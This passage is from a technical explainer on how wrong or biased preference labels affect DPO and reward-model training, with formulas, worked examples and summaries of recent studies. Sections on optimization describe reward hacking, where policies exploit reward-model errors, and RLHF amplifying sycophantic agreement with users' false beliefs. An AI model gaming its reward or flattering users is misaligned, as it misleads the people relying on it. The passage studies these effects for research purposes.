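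| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 13.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 46.0 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 0.80 | none | 13.9 |

The margin shrinks most for strong preferences, because at this flip rate the average label cannot exceed 0.8. Lowering β to 0.054 would restore the margin for p = 0.8 to 13.9, but the margin for p = 0.99 would reach only 25 instead of 46.

Real flip rates also differ between pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more errors than simple ones. Uneven rates can change which preferences look strongest. If 80 percent of people prefer the better response on an easy prompt with a flip rate of 0.05, the label is 0.77. If 90 percent prefer it on a hard prompt with a flip rate of 0.3, the label is 0.66. Both labels favor the better response, but the stronger preference has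 the smaller target margin.

### A systematic error can reverse it

Suppose 60 percent of people would prefer a short response to a long one if they read both carefully. If 20 percent of the votes are flipped at random, the short response gets 56 percent of the votes. Suppose instead that one annotator in five always picks the longer response without reading. The short response then gets 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 percent, and the target margin falls from 4.1 without errors to −0.8. The careless annotators change only 12 percent of the votes, compared with 20 percent for the random flips, but all their errors favor the longer response.

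Larger panels help when the errors are random flips and hurt when some annotators always pick the longer response. With random flips, the short response wins a majority of five votes 61 percent of the time and is almost certain to win a majority of 1,001. With the biased annotators, it wins 46 percent of the time with five votes and about 10 percent with 1,001, because more votes give a more precise estimate of its biased share, which is below half.

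*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists several labeling errors, including preferring longer answers because they look more helpful and choosing fluent wrong answers over clumsy right ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in an annotator's state during the work distort the labels. If tired annotators all start to favor the answer that is easier to read, their errors will not cancel out when the labels are aggregated.

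In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze a systematic error that remains even with unlimited data. They consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief, where some responses agree with the user and others correct the mistake. For each pair with one response of each kind, they take the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing one, and they average these over all such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the votes, the reward model gives agreeing responses a higher average score than correcting ones exactly when this average is positive.

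Even if a majority prefers the agreeing response on most pairs, its average log-odds of winning can be negative. Suppose it wins 60–40 on nine pairs out of ten and loses 99–1 on the tenth. The average is then slightly negative because the loss on the tenth pair is so lopsided.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since that person may share the misconception. ChatGPT users are in this position when they are asked for feedback.

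A systematic error does little harm if it is unrelated to the content of the responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score makes the scores wrong but doesn't change their order. Afsharrad and colleagues found something similar with graded labels. RewardBench accuracy was 84.3 percent without noise, between 80.8 and 84.6 percent with systematic shifts in the labels, and 80.4 percent with a quarter of the labels randomized. A bias toward longer responses is more dangerous than a general shift because it favors an identifiable kind of response, which the policy can learn to produce.

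### How far a label error moves the margin

Random and systematic errors both reach the policy through the soft label, so one rule covers their effect on the target. Conservative DPO has a target margin of m = log(p/(1 − p))/β. Its derivative with respect to p is 1/(βp(1 − p)), so a small error δ in the label moves the target by about

δ / (β p(1 − p)).

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95, so the same small label error moves the target about five times as far at 0.95 as at 0.5. Halving β doubles the movement at every p. The table shows the effect of a label that is 0.05 too low.

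| Correct label | Recorded label | Margin lost, by the rule (β = 0.1) | Margin lost, exactly (β = 0.1) | Margin lost, exactly (β = 0.05) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 14.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 50.5 | 18.4 | 36.9 |

When the correct label is near 1, such as 0.95, the rule is accurate only for errors much smaller than 0.05. It overstates the effect of a label that is too low and understates the effect of one that is too high. If an error raises the label from 0.95 to 1, there is no longer a finite target.

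A change in margin multiplies the odds between the two responses by e raised to that change. Lowering a label from 0.50 to 0.45 reduces the margin by 2.0, which divides the odds by 7.4. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.90 reduces the margin by 7.5, which divides the odds by about 1,800. The larger factor often changes the policy's output less. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, lowering the label from 0.50 to 0.45 cuts the first response's share from 50 percent to 12 percent. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.90 still leaves the second response with a probability below one in a billion.

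A small label error can change which response the trained policy prefers when the reference policy strongly favors the worse one, as it can with long texts. Suppose the reference policy gives the worse response a log-probability 25 higher than the better one's. A label of 0.95 sets a target margin of 29.4, which is enough for the trained policy to write the better response 99 percent of the time. With a label of 0.90, the target margin is 22.0, and the policy writes the better response only about 5 percent of the time.

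### Where the rule stops holding

The rule describes the end of training, and preference training often stops long before that. The push on a pair's margin m is β(p − σ(βm)), so an error δ in the label changes the push by βδ, whatever p is. Early in training, an error therefore has the same effect on close and lopsided votes, and a smaller β reduces that effect. The factor of five between p = 0.95 and p = 0.5 appears only as the margin nears its target. There, the push back toward the target is proportional to β²p(1 − p), which is small at p = 0.95, so an error can shift the final margin further and the margin takes about five times as long to settle.

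A language model uses the same parameters for every pair, so it doesn't learn a separate margin for each one. If it treats 100 similar pairs alike, reversing one of their 100 single-vote labels changes the average label by only 0.01. Random errors in the other labels partly cancel that change, but errors that all favor longer responses add up.

Sharing can also spread an error to pairs that nobody labeled. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) considers three responses in a Bradley-Terry model. In the data, people prefer A to C with probability 0.99 and C to B with probability 0.02. The model infers the preference between A and B by adding the two score gaps. If training ends with 0.9801 instead of 0.99 for the first pair, the inferred probability that people prefer A to B is 0.50. If it ends with 0.9999, the paper gives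 0.96, though its formula gives 0.995. A one percent change in a near-certain preference can thus determine whether the model predicts any preference between A and B.

This follows from the sensitivity rule. Near 0.99, a small change in probability requires a large change in the score gap, and a change in the gap most affects the probability for a pair that is otherwise close to even. The example is a calculation, not a measurement of a trained model, and direct votes on A against B would reduce the error. It is still a reason to distrust labels very close to 0 or 1 when few votes support them.

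The rule also fails for losses without a finite target. If a pair appears once with the wrong winner, ordinary DPO keeps pushing the pair's margin in the wrong direction until training stops or other pairs counteract it. Soft IPO has a finite target, and a label error δ moves that target by δ/β at every p, so the same error has no more effect on the target for lopsided votes than for close ones.

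### How much extra data random flips require

A finite dataset adds sampling error to the shrinkage. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, bound the error that remains when a corrected version of the DPO loss undoes the shrinkage on average. For a fixed β, the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones is at most of order

(1 / (γ(1 − 2ε))) × √(d/n).

Here n is the number of labeled pairs, d is the number of parameters the method learns, and ε is the flip rate, which must be known and below one half. γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the pairs and policies considered. Because that slope equals p(1 − p), γ is small when the policy can predict probabilities near 0 or 1. The full expression also has β in the denominator, so it contains the same product, βp(1 − p), as the sensitivity rule.

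In this simple form, the bound assumes a log-linear policy, in which each response's log-probability is a weighted sum of d fixed features, apart from a normalizing constant. Training only the last layer of a language model comes close to this. The bound also assumes that the features vary enough among the reference policy's responses, because the weight of a feature that never changes can't be estimated from comparisons. If the policy is a full neural network, the bound has an additional term that doesn't go to zero as n grows.

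To keep the bound at the same level when labels flip at rate ε, n must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)². That is 1.6 times the data at a flip rate of 0.1, 2.8 times at 0.2, 6.3 times at 0.3 and 25 times at 0.4. The factor is squared because flips shrink the signal in each label by a factor of 1 − 2ε, while the sampling error of an average falls only with the square root of n.

The same factor can be used to compare the earlier options of collecting more pairs or more votes per pair. Ten thousand pairs with single votes that are wrong 20 percent of the time carry about as much information as 3,600 clean pairs. Using the same 10,000 votes for five-person majorities gives 2,000 pairs with an error rate of 6 percent, equivalent to about 1,560 clean pairs. Single votes are therefore better for training a single model when errors are random.

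These ratios come from an upper bound, so they are a rough guide to how the amount of data needed grows and can't predict it for a particular run. They also apply only to the corrected loss. With ordinary DPO, more data brings the policy closer to the shrunken margins instead of the correct ones.

### Ranking new pairs after noisy training

Random flips leave the direction of a preference intact, so a model trained on them might still rank new pairs correctly. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) work out when it does. They measure the fraction of new pairs for which the policy's margin has the wrong sign. They assume that training stops after a limited number of steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, which is closer to practice than assuming a fully converged model.

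The analysis covers two kinds of noise. In mislabeled data, every label flips with the same probability ε. In uncertain data, the label favors the better response with probability σ(gap/ω), where the gap is the true difference in score and a larger ω makes the label more random. Uncertain labels are therefore wrong most often when the two scores are close. At ω = 1, these "errors" are the minority votes that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and a developer who wants to estimate vote shares would not count them as errors.

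Im and Li get their result for simplified data. Each example belongs to one of two groups, and each group has a different token as its correct answer. The model represents each example as a vector. All the vectors have the same length, and each group's vectors cluster around a different direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that such vectors did have nearly equal lengths and pointed in similar directions.

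Their theorem says that if the clusters are far enough apart, the error rate on new pairs stays below a constant times

exp(−dk² / (5(2 + k))),

where d is the length of the vector's list of coordinates and k measures how tightly each group clusters. The guarantee holds for flip rates up to one half minus a term of order ((2 + k)/k) × √(log N / N), where N is the number of training examples. So with tight clusters and plenty of data, even a flip rate not far below one half does little harm to the ranking.

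With d = 512, the exponential is about 0.00004 at k = 0.5 but 0.47 at k = 0.125, where the guarantee is nearly meaningless. For loosely clustered data, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(k²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic factors, and this expression shares a factor with the bound for the corrected loss. The expected error rate rises roughly linearly as the flip rate nears one half, where the error rate is also one half.

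Im and Li checked the theory on artificial data with 512 coordinates, training linear models on 200 to 2,000 examples and averaging 100 runs per setting. Accuracy stayed high at higher flip rates when clusters were tighter and datasets larger. They then fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements about an AI system's behavior, with flip rates from 0 to 0.5. One set concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other a willingness to make acausal trades (cooperation with agents one has no contact with). The two answers were much further apart in the model's representation for the second set (18.3 compared with 5.1), and accuracy on that set stayed high at higher flip rates. The pattern was similar for DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method that uses a hinge loss.

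The effect of label errors depends on the model as well as the data. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B separated the answers most clearly and was the most robust, while the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 was the least robust on both sets. Im and Li suggest measuring this separation before training and using a noise-resistant method when the separation is small.

The result is much more reassuring about rankings than about policies, because what a model writes depends on the size of its margins as well as their sign. The theory covers only single-token answers, whereas ordinary preference pairs contain long texts that differ in many ways. The main theorem also assumes that labels flip independently, so it does not cover errors caused by a shared preference for longer answers.

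### How optimization finds a reward model's errors

A reward model that ranks most pairs correctly can still work poorly in training, because training favors responses with high scores. A response can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 4 responses then has an average error of 1.0, and the highest-scoring of 100 has an average error of 2.5.

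*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and returns the one with the highest score. The paper compares the result to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Reinforcement learning also favors responses whose scores are too high. Its ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the score and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. An error in r therefore affects the policy as much as an equal difference in real quality. If the errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, and unrelated to quality, the average error in the scores of the policy's responses is s²/β. With s = 0.3, that is 0.9 at β = 0.1 and 1.8 at β = 0.05.

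Overrated responses don't always make the policy worse. If quality and the errors each have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent, the highest-scoring of 100 responses is 1.8 above average in quality, compared with 2.5 for perfect scores. Quality declines when the errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Khalaf and colleagues give an example in which quality rises with the score over most of the range and then drops to zero at the top. Average quality is 0.19 with one sample, 0.68 with 12 and 0.27 with 100.

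Wrong labels are one source of error in a reward model. Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either correct labels or 25 percent label noise, and used a larger reward model in place of human judgment. They then used each small model to choose among up to 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In many runs, as the number of responses grew, the larger model's score for the chosen response rose at first and then fell. This reversal was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less data, but it also occurred with correct labels.

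Label errors have a similar effect in reinforcement learning. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) compared a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on clean labels with one trained after 30 percent of the labels had been flipped. The policy's true score kept improving with the clean model but declined late in training with the noisy one. The policy also moved further from the reference policy with the noisy model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that 15 percent label noise lowered the true score for every training algorithm it tested. Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40 percent of the labels on pairs of movie reviews, which lowered the average sentiment score after training from 0.99 to 0.88 for ordinary DPO and from 0.99 to 0.78 for reinforcement learning with a reward model.

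The extra movement away from the reference policy can occur when the reward model is trained on limited data. Such a model can memorize individual wrong labels, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes, and give high scores to responses that merely resemble a wrongly labeled winner. The policy can then move a long way toward those responses without improving. The shrinkage formula predicts less movement because it assumes unlimited data. Under that assumption, flips should reduce the gaps between scores and keep the policy closer to where it started.

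Randomness in labels does not always have a large effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The labels either always favored the better response or came from random Bradley-Terry draws. A curve of the same square-root-logarithmic form fit the results well in both cases. Bradley-Terry draws favor the worse response frequently only when the two responses are close in quality, and picking the worse one then makes little difference.

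A systematic bias gives optimization a more consistent target. Shapira and colleagues show that, under weak optimization, the frequency of agreement with a user's false belief changes by approximately

(1/β) × q(1 − q) × (average score gap),

where q is the reference policy's probability of agreeing and the gap is the average score of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. (The paper writes β for the inverse of the KL coefficient.) Stronger optimization can produce a large change from a small gap. If every agreeing response scores 0.1 higher than every correcting one and β = 0.1, agreement rises from 30 percent to 54 percent. A reference policy that agrees only 1 percent of the time would end up at less than 3 percent, so a model that is already confident of the facts has some protection.

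To measure how common such gaps are, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling produced more agreement on those questions and less on the others.

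The experiment shows that a score gap predicts which way optimization moves the model. It doesn't show that annotators caused the gap, because the researchers used existing reward models and did not examine the votes behind them. A reward model could also score the wrong answer higher because it had limited training data or learned the facts poorly. Separating these causes would require training reward models on the same pairs with and without the suspected bias in the votes.

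## Measuring what bad labels cost

The most direct way to measure how much label errors harm a model is to add some on purpose, retrain the model and compare the results. Most such experiments flip labels at random, and a few use errors that resemble the mistakes people make.

### The 2024 curve

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) studied two tasks: summarizing Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and giving helpful answers in a dialogue (part of Anthropic's data). A 770-million-parameter T5 model wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. They treated an 11-billion-parameter reward model's choices as the correct labels, corrupted a set fraction of them, and trained the T5 model on the pairs with DPO at β = 0.5. They then measured the win rate, the share of test prompts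 on which the same reward model scored the trained model's response above one from before preference training.

There were three kinds of error. Random noise gives every label the same probability of being flipped. Stochastic noise draws each winner at random from a Bradley-Terry model, as with the uncertain data in Im and Li's analysis. Gaussian noise adds a random error to each response's score before the two scores are compared. Stochastic and Gaussian noise therefore mostly affect pairs with similar scores.

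When less than 30 percent of the labels were wrong, raising that share by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45 percent of the labels were wrong, since the win rate stayed above one half. At 50 percent, where the labels contain no information, training made the model worse.

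The abstract reports only the steepest loss, 30 points for a 10-point increase in noise, and later papers often repeat this figure as if it held at every noise rate. It overstates the loss at least threefold for a dataset with 10 or 20 percent wrong labels. The theory of random flips would predict a steep loss at high noise rates, since the number of pairs needed to match clean labels quadruples between flip rates of 0.4 and 0.45.

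At the same noise rate, all three kinds of noise did similar harm. This is surprising, because choosing the worse of two nearly equal responses should matter less than choosing the worse of two very different ones. Each point on the curve averages only five to ten runs, so a modest difference among the three could have gone unnoticed.

Whether filtering helped depended on the kind of noise. Dropping pairs with similar scores raised the win rate under stochastic and Gaussian noise, even at a threshold that removed more than half the data. It did not help against random noise, which is as common on pairs with very different scores as on pairs with similar ones. However, the filter used the true scores, which no developer has. Raising β or the dropout rate did not help.

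### Repetitions with newer models

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment by flipping labels in real datasets. GPT-5 compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test, in which GPT-4o-mini compared each model's responses with a fixed reference response. The table gives win rates in percent for ordinary DPO.

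| Model | Training data | Judge | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Anthropic dialogue | GPT-5 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TL;DR | GPT-5 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | Anthropic dialogue | GPT-5 | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | TL;DR | GPT-5 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Anthropic dialogue | GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 |
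| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | UltraFeedback | GPT-4o-mini | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |

None of these curves drops suddenly. In the GPT-5 rows, the first 20 points of added flips lower the win rate by 5 to 9 points, and the next 20 lower it by 8 to 11. These losses are larger than they look, because a win rate of 50 percent in these rows means no improvement. On TL;DR, flipping 20 percent of the labels removed about a third of the gain from training, and flipping 40 percent removed about three quarters.

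Wang and colleagues point out that the original labels already contain errors. If a quarter of them were wrong, flipping 20 and 40 percent of the labels would bring the error rate to 35 and 45 percent. The experiment would then cover the range where steep losses begin on the 2024 curve, but its losses would still be smaller.

Win rate falls even less in the results from Nishimori and colleagues, by about five points when 40 percent of the labels are flipped. Their model was already instruction-tuned and may have often beaten the reference responses before DPO. The main results don't include its win rate before DPO, so readers can't tell what fraction of the gain the flips removed. Each figure comes from ten random seeds, which varied the generated responses but not the training run.

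A noisy judge also makes differences in win rate look smaller than they are. If the judge errs at random on a quarter of comparisons, every difference shrinks by half, so a real loss of ten points appears as five.

Label noise did more harm in some other experiments. Liang and colleagues reported in 2024 that flipping 20 percent of the labels lowered DPO's win rate by up to 14.4 percent and IPO's by 5.0 percent. Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on the flipped labels and used them to pick the best of 20 responses. With Qwen on the dialogue data, the win rate fell from 63.4 to 55.5 and then to 43.9 percent as label noise increased, so choosing with the reward model trained on the noisiest labels was worse than taking Qwen's default response.

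A random label is still right about half the time, so the share of labels randomized in an experiment needs to be halved before it is compared with an error rate. Afsharrad and colleagues randomized different shares of the labels in HelpSteer2. RewardBench accuracy was 80.4 percent with a quarter of the labels randomized, 75.7 percent with half randomized (roughly a quarter reversed), and 53.2 percent, close to chance, with all of them randomized.

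### Errors that all favor the same feature

Annotators' real mistakes are often systematic. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, measured what a shared bias does to a model trained with DPO. They added a signature to every response in a public dataset, using first names that signal a gender and a race, then simulated 60 annotators, with four labeling each pair of responses. The average bias added about 1.0 to the log-odds of choosing a response with the favored kind of name, so an annotator with that bias would choose it over an equally good response 73 percent of the time. Ordinary DPO raised the model's probability of using the favored kind of name from 0.5 to 0.96.

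A bias of 1.0 changes at most a quarter of the votes on pairs where only one response has the favored name, and none on the other pairs. In the repetitions above, random flips at a similar rate lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but here the bias changed the model's behavior almost completely. A win rate might not show the change at all, because a name at the end of a response hardly affects how useful the response is. Larger panels wouldn't help, since most of their members would share the bias.

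Labels from real annotators had a similar effect. When Ferrara and colleagues used DPO to train a model on 30,847 individual judgments from MultiPref, its answers became longer. A modified loss that estimates the annotators' bias removed about half of the lengthening and 81 to 95 percent of the shift toward favored names.

A developer can't tell from the votes alone whether the preference for length was a mistake. Raising the score of every long response by some amount, while lowering every annotator's bias toward length by the same amount, leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. The votes are therefore equally consistent with long answers being better and with annotators merely liking length, and the developer has to choose between the two explanations.

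### More pairs or better ones

A developer often has to choose between a large dataset with doubtful labels and a smaller, checked one. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after checking. People verified a small part under a strict protocol. Language models labeled more pairs using the verified ones as examples, and reward models trained on the results helped filter the rest.

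In tests on an earlier collection of 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set did not improve the reward model, but scores kept rising as the researchers added checked pairs. About 290,000 checked pairs, or 1.8 percent of the collection, were enough to train an 8-billion-parameter reward model that beat the previous best open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

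Random errors alone would not easily explain this. By the formula for random flips, 12 million pairs with a flip rate of 30 percent carry about as much information as 1.9 million clean ones, which should have improved on a small starting set. It seems more likely that many errors went in the same direction, or that many pairs taught the model nothing new.

The experiment doesn't isolate the flip rate, because checking changed which pairs remained as well as their labels, favoring pairs on which people, language models and reward models agree. The best evidence about the labels comes from the discarded pairs. Reversing their labels and putting them back raised the scores at every stage, so many of the original labels were probably wrong. For the final 8-billion-parameter model, the average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6, although returning the pairs also enlarged the dataset.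 All these scores measure reward models, not the policies a developer would train with them.

In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues varied what annotators could use when checking preference pairs. A reward model trained on the starting data scored 71.0. Adding pairs checked by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score to 71.4. When annotators also had a language model's notes on the task and the relevant criteria, the score was 72.1, and when they had search engines and AI assistants as well, it was 74.2. The three sets contained different pairs, and models trained on them before checking differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain could therefore be chance, but the 3.2-point gain is too large to be. In a separate comparison, checking by language models without human examples added 0.1 points, while human checking added 2.3.

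In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small model on part of Anthropic's human labels, had it label the remaining pairs and kept the 30 percent it was most confident about. Policies trained on the model's labels for these pairs did better than policies trained on human labels for all the remaining pairs.

That result is weaker evidence than it appears. Each setting had only one training run. The evaluation also used a reward model as the judge, so part of the gain may come from preferences that the small model and the judge share. Finally, the score measures improvement over a starting model, and each policy's starting model was trained on responses selected using that policy's labels, so the two policies may have been compared against different baselines.

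### Testing one's own pipeline

Published curves for the effect of label errors differ so much that a developer who needs a figure should measure the effect on their own data and model. The first step is to build a test set. If the same people label the training and test pairs, a model can score well by learning their shared habits, so the test needs new annotators as well as new prompts. Splitting an existing dataset by both annotator and prompt wastes many votes and leaves few for the test. Holding out a fifth of each leaves only about 4 percent, or roughly 1,200 of the 30,847 MultiPref judgments. A separate test set, with votes from people recruited elsewhere, avoids this waste and is more likely to reveal a bias that the original annotators share.

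The developer can then compare the model's preference probabilities with the held-out votes. These probabilities are σ(β × m) for DPO and σ of the score gap for a reward model. To make the comparison, the developer groups test pairs by predicted probability and plots the average vote share in each group. If responses with a predicted probability of 0.9 win only 70 percent of the votes, the model is overconfident, which is expected after training on majority labels.

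Grouping by vote share would give a misleading plot. Small panels often exaggerate a response's popularity, so a perfect model would look underconfident on 5–0 votes.

The next step is to flip 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the training labels and retrain, with several random seeds at each level. If a fraction e of the labels was already wrong, flipping a fraction f at random brings the error rate to

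e + f − 2ef.

Randomly flipping 10 percent of the labels in a dataset with 20 percent errors raises the error rate to 26 percent. The resulting drop in performance roughly indicates how much performance would improve if six points of the existing errors were removed. An expert can label a random sample of pairs to estimate the original error rate.

Developers should test other kinds of label flips besides random ones. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) makes a flip more likely when two options are close in strength. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flips labels according to length, which creates a bias toward shorter responses. By using the same number of flips in each version, a developer can see whether the pattern of errors matters, provided they also record the length of the trained model's responses.

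A comparison of aggregation rules is fair only at equal annotation cost. With the earlier budget of 10,000 votes, the developer can label 2,000 five-vote pairs by majority, by vote share and by reliability-weighted posterior, then train one model on each version. The comparison should also include a model trained on 10,000 single-vote pairs. The developer needs to tune β separately for each kind of label, because soft labels regularize training, and that alone can change the win rate. Distinguishing a 52 percent win rate from 50 percent takes about 2,400 test prompts, before allowing for differences between training runs.

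The developer should break down the results by how far annotators agree. Majority labels and vote shares are identical on unanimous pairs, so an overall average dilutes any difference between the two. Disagreement also limits the accuracy a model can reach. On pairs that divide people 60–40, no model can match more than 60 percent of individual votes. If half the test pairs split this way and 95 percent of people agree on the rest, the highest possible accuracy is 77.5 percent. The developer should use one set of votes to sort pairs by agreement and another to score the model, because small panels are sometimes unanimous by chance.

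### Reward-model accuracy and the trained policy

Comparing reward models by their accuracy on held-out pairs avoids the expensive step of training a policy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this shortcut with ten 8-billion-parameter reward models, trained with different fractions of labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. They then compared each copy's accuracy with its policy regret, meaning how much improvement a policy lost by training on the copy instead of the true reward.

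The rank correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Copies with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. Calibration error predicted regret far worse, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. A calibration plot is therefore a good check on whether a model has learned the vote shares, but a poor predictor of how well the policy will perform. Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for accuracy only slightly, from about 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.67 for reinforcement learning.

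Other studies found a weaker link between reward model accuracy and policy performance. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), eight strong reward models matched to the policy scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark, yet the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best of these policies came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score. *R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. Their accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated only 0.37 with policy performance, compared with 0.95 for a score that also checked the reasons. However, the accuracies all fell between 73 and 76 percent, a narrow range that makes any correlation hard to detect.

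Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer an explanation. In the simplest case they analyze, training raises a response's logit (its log-probability before normalization) at a rate of

π(y) × (r(y) − average score).

If the policy writes a mediocre response 30 percent of the time and that response scores 0.1 above average, its logit rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The logit of an excellent response that scores 0.8 above average, but which the policy writes only 1 percent of the time, rises at a rate of 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The policy can therefore settle on the mediocre response for a long time, and a reward model that wrongly gave that response a low score would speed up learning. An error on a response the policy almost never writes has hardly any effect.

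Ordinary accuracy counts all of these errors equally. Versions that account for how much harm each error is likely to do usually predicted policy performance better, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. The theory assumes a single prompt and a simple kind of policy, but the experiments used real language models.

### Policies that misrank their own training pairs

Another check is whether the trained policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that most preference-tuned models do so on fewer than 60 percent of pairs in common datasets. On one validation set, four public models did so on 40 to 42 percent of pairs, or 53 to 54 percent after adjusting for length. Perfectly optimizing their training objectives would typically have given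 73 to 99 percent.

Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on Anthropic's preference pairs. At its lowest validation loss, the model correctly ranked fewer than 10 percent of the sampled training pairs that the reference policy had ranked wrongly.

DPO's loss depends on how far the policy has shifted toward the preferred response relative to the reference policy, not on which response is now more probable. Suppose the reference policy gives the rejected response a log-probability 25 higher than the preferred one's. At β = 0.1, the loss on that pair must fall from 0.693 to below 0.079 before the preferred response becomes the more probable one. If the trained policy still ranks the rejected response higher, that is therefore not evidence that the label was wrong or that training ignored the pair.

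A model that gets better at ranking responses doesn't necessarily get better at writing them. Early in DPO training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. In the GDPO experiments, models trained with conservative DPO similarly predicted labels well but wrote weaker plans.

### Judges that share the labels' biases

Win rates avoid these problems by measuring what the policy writes, but an AI judge may share the annotators' mistakes. If both favor long answers, a policy that learns to pad its answers will appear to improve. Correcting for length can change the conclusion, as it did when Cho and colleagues compared their vote-based loss with DPO on UltraFeedback.

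A developer can measure the judge's bias by having held-out annotators repeat a random sample of its comparisons. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of the agreement rate is about two percentage points. But the overall rate can hide a bias. Suppose people prefer the longer response two thirds of the time, and the judge agrees with them on 90 percent of those comparisons but only 60 percent of the others. Overall agreement is 80 percent, but the judge disagrees with people four times as often when they prefer the shorter response.

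## Correcting for wrong labels during training

Combining votes does not remove every label error, and it cannot help when a pair has only one vote. Developers can reduce the harm from the remaining errors by changing the training loss. Every such loss must assume something about how the errors arise, because a recorded label looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

### When the flip rate is known

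Suppose labels flip at random with a known probability ε below one half. Let ℓ be the DPO loss on the recorded label, −log σ(βm), and let ℓ′ be the loss with the winner and loser swapped, −log σ(−βm). Chowdhury and colleagues train on

((1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′) / (1 − 2ε),

and call the method robust DPO (rDPO). To see why it works, write T for the loss on the correct label and F for the loss on the reversed one. With probability 1 − ε the record is correct, so ℓ = T and ℓ′ = F. With probability ε they swap places. The average of the numerator is

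(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)T − εF] + ε[(1 − ε)F − εT] = [(1 − ε)² − ε²]T = (1 − 2ε)T.

The terms in F cancel, and dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves T. On average, the noisy data therefore give the same loss as clean data.

Swapping the winner and loser adds exactly βm to the loss, so rDPO's formula simplifies to ℓ − εβm/(1 − 2ε). Label smoothing, which is conservative DPO with the same ε for every pair, simplifies to ℓ + εβm. Random flips move the average label toward one half. The two corrections have opposite signs, so rDPO reverses that shift while label smoothing adds to it.

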